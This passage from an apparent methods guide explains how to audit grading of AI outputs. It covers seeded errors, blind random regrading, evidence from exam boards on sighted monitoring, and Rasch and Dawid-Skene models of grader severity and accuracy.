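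A team can test a checker, as opposed to the person who gives the first grade, by attaching wrong grades to some answers and counting how many the checker overturns. If a checker catches 28 of 40 of these seeded errors, the estimated catch rate, *c*, is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. The team should also count how often the checker overturns grades that an investigation has confirmed, because a checker who overturned every grade would catch every seeded error.

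Seeds have to look like ordinary work. In an American study that Meadows and Billington describe, researchers slipped photocopied scripts into examiners' normal allocations, and some examiners admitted treating the photocopies differently. Seeds should also resemble real mistakes, since reviewers catch a swapped digit far more often than a misapplied rule. Adding many seeds makes errors more common, which could make reviewers more alert than usual and inflate the catch rate. The team also has to remove every seed before anyone uses the grades.

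Pinot de Moira's models suggest that, for a given set of quality-control settings, pairing examiners who blindly mark the same work can be more likely to identify an unreliable one than planting seeds, which are answers a senior examiner has already marked. When peers disagree, though, somebody still has to find out who is wrong.

### Random blind regrading

Planting mistakes in the grades tests how well reviewers catch them, but it doesn't show how many real mistakes remain. To estimate that number, a team can draw a random sample of approved grades and have someone grade the same outputs again without seeing the original grades.

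Suppose a regrader disagrees with 20 of 200 approved pass-or-fail grades. The disagreement rate is 10%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives an interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%.

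The interval covers sampling error only, and disagreement is not yet error, because the regrader may be the one who is wrong. If the approved grades are wrong at a rate *e*, the regrader is wrong at a rate *f* and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree at the rate

*e* + *f* − 2*ef*.

If the two graders disagree on 10% of grades, the original grader's error rate, *e*, is 10% if the regrader is never wrong, about 5.6% if the regrader is wrong 5% of the time, and zero if the regrader is wrong 10% of the time. Shared error raises the error rate implied by the same level of disagreement. If both graders are equally accurate, each is wrong about 5.3% of the time when their errors are unrelated and about 9.2% of the time when their errors correlate at 0.4.

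The team should then investigate the 20 disagreements fully, by opening sources and checking claims. Suppose 12 of the approved grades turn out to be wrong. The team should also investigate some of the 180 agreements. If it checks 60 at random and finds two errors, it can expect about six in all 180, which raises the estimate from 12 wrong grades to 18, or 9% of the sample. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 180 agreements could plausibly contain anywhere from 2 to 20 errors.

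Random selection matters because doubtful cases have more errors, so an audit that favors them overstates the error rate. Suppose an LLM judge disagrees with 100 of 1,000 approved grades, and 40 of those 100 are wrong, as are 18 of the other 900. The true error rate is 5.8%, but an audit of all 100 disagreements and 50 of the agreements would find about 41 errors in 150 grades, or 27%. The team can recover the right figure by scaling up each group separately, but only if it recorded how it chose each item. Here that gives 40 + 900 × (1/50) = 58 errors in 1,000 grades.

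The right sample size depends on the question. Al-Bayatti and Jones (2005), in *NAA Enhancing the Quality of Marking Project*, had 98 scripts re-marked and found that beyond a certain size, larger samples added little precision. Al-Bayatti and Jones calculated, according to Tisi and colleagues, that 13 scripts were enough to detect an average difference of two marks out of 30 between an experienced examiner and a senior one. Estimating how often rare errors occur takes a far larger sample. If a regrader disagrees with 4 of 200 grades, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the highest plausible rate is more than six times the lowest.

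Audits also need repeating because graders' accuracy can change. Tisi and colleagues describe an analysis of an American literature exam in which most examiners stayed equally accurate throughout, but some changed significantly. In *OMIBench*, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave every olympiad problem for an AI benchmark at least one independent audit and checked a random 5% each week. The same schedule would work for grades.

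### Monitoring with the marks visible

The regrader must not see the approved grade. Exam boards have learned how misleading an audit can be when the original marks are visible, because they monitored paper marking that way for years. Each examiner chose 50 of their own marked scripts, and a team leader re-marked at least 15 of them while able to see the examiner's marks and comments. The board used the result to decide whether to adjust all of that examiner's marks.

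*Exploring Second Phase Samples* (Billington, 2009) compared this method with two others for 12 examiners of an A-level exam in sport and physical education. In both alternatives, the examiners marked clean scripts that the principal examiner had already chosen and marked. They did this online for one method and on paper for the other. The principal examiner then re-marked clean copies of 157 scripts, chosen at random from the ordinary work of five of the examiners.

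The table gives the average gap between the examiner's mark and the senior one, as a percentage of the largest gap possible.

| Scripts compared | All 12 examiners | The five examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's own choice, marks visible | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Principal examiner's choice, clean, online | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Principal examiner's choice, clean, on paper | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Random ordinary work, clean | – | 8.9% |

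The usual method made the five examiners look almost three times as accurate as they were in their ordinary work. It was also poor at identifying who needed help. One examiner had the second-smallest gap under the usual method, at 2.4%, but the largest in ordinary work, at 12.1%. The clean samples gave a much better estimate of the average, but they didn't reliably identify the weakest examiners either.

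Billington largely blames the visible marks, and Meadows's data on live marking, described earlier, support this explanation. But the examiners had chosen which scripts to submit, and probably avoided the ones they were least sure about. Team leaders re-marked the submitted scripts, whereas the principal examiner provided the marks for the others, and examiners often agree more closely with their own team leader. The study can't separate these effects. A manager who audits AI grades by asking evaluators for examples and reading them with the grades visible would have all of these problems.

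### Estimating severity with many-facet Rasch

Once a team has blind grades, statistical models can use them to estimate how graders differ. Many-facet Rasch analysis estimates severity when different people grade different outputs. The input is a table with one row per grade, which lists the output, the criterion, the grader and the grade. The model assumes that the odds of a grade being *k* rather than *k* − 1 depend on four quantities:

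ln(*P*k / *P*k−1) = quality of output − difficulty of criterion − severity of grader − difficulty of step *k*.

Here *P*k is the probability of grade *k*, and ln is the natural logarithm. Software searches for the values that make the table of grades most likely. With pass-or-fail grades, suppose an output's quality is 2, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5 and the step's difficulty is 0. A grader with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 1.5 and passes the output 82% of the time, while a grader with a severity of 1 passes it 62% of the time.

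The analysis then estimates the grade each output would have received from an average grader. It also flags people who grade inconsistently, for example by failing outputs that even harsh colleagues pass. It works only if the graders' assignments overlap. If one person grades all of chatbot A's answers and another grades all of chatbot B's, you can't tell from the table whether low grades are due to a harsh grader or a bad chatbot.

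The corrections depend on accurate severity estimates. Meadows and Billington cite a study of an English writing test in which examiners' estimated severity on one occasion correlated at only 0.30 with their severity on another, and the researchers found it hard to defend adjusting scores on that basis. Adjusting for severity also doesn't correct inconsistent grading. In 1977, Murphy studied an exam board's simpler adjustments to its examiners' marks. In three English exams, the adjustments moved about 40% of the marks further from the mark a senior examiner would have given. Because the model measures severity relative to the other graders, it can't detect when all of them are too lenient.

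The model also assumes that different people's grades are independent once quality, difficulty and severity are accounted for. In sighted review, the second grade depends directly on the first. If a checker is naturally one point more generous than the evaluator but moves two-thirds of the way towards each visible grade, the checker will appear only a third of a point more generous. Because the model treats the two grades as separate evidence, it will also overstate the precision of its estimate of the output's quality.

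### Estimating accuracy with Dawid-Skene

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for labels such as pass and fail. It estimates each grader's accuracy without anyone supplying the right answers. The input is a table of who gave which label to which output, and the calculation runs in a loop:

1. Take the majority's label as a first guess at each output's true label.
2. Estimate the share of outputs that are good, and how often each grader passes good outputs and bad ones.
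3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 80% of answers are good. Three graders each pass 95% of good answers, but two are lenient and pass 70% of bad ones, while the third is stricter and passes 10%. Now suppose both lenient graders pass an answer and the strict one fails it. The probability that an answer is good and gets these three labels is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.036. The probability that it is bad and gets them is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.088. The answer therefore has a 29% chance of being good, so the strict grader's fail outweighs the two passes.

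Multiplying the rates in this way is valid only if the graders' mistakes are unrelated once the true label is fixed. For example, suppose half of all answers are good and three graders are each right 70% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. The checker sees the evaluator's grade and always copies it, while the third grader works blind. For independent graders who are right with probabilities *a* and *b*,

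2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

The evaluator and checker agree every time, so the left side is 1, which requires both to be always right. Each agrees with the blind grader 58% of the time, so the blind grader must be right 58% of the time. The method would rate the evaluator and checker as perfect and the blind grader as barely better than chance, although all three are equally good. If the checker defers to the evaluator in only half of their disagreements, the estimates are about 88% for the evaluator and checker and 60% for the blind grader.

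Shared error among blind graders distorts the estimates in the same direction, and a low effective number of graders may be a sign of this. A team should therefore use only blind grades in either model and include some outputs it has fully investigated. In Dawid-Skene, it can hold those outputs' labels at the right answer, so that graders' agreement on a wrong answer no longer counts as evidence for it.

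### What to record

None of these checks is possible if the software keeps only the final grade. If a checker's edit replaces the evaluator's grade, the team cannot count overturns or find out whether they were right. A team needs to record the following during the work, since most of it cannot be reconstructed later.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every grade on every criterion, with the grader, stage and time | Counting overturns and estimating severity |
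| What each grader could see, including earlier grades, comments and AI suggestions | Separating blind grades from sighted ones |
| The private grade and the final grade | Measuring agreement and the pull of the earlier grade |
| An explicit confirmation, and whether the checker would have given the same grade | Telling agreement from "defensible" |
| Time spent and sources opened | Finding possible rubber-stamping |
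| Why each output went to a reviewer, and its chance of selection | Estimating error rates for the whole queue |
| Which grades were seeds | Measuring catch rates and removing the seeds |
| Versions of the rubric and any LLM judge | Explaining sudden changes in grades |
| The result of each investigation, with its evidence | Telling errors from disagreements |
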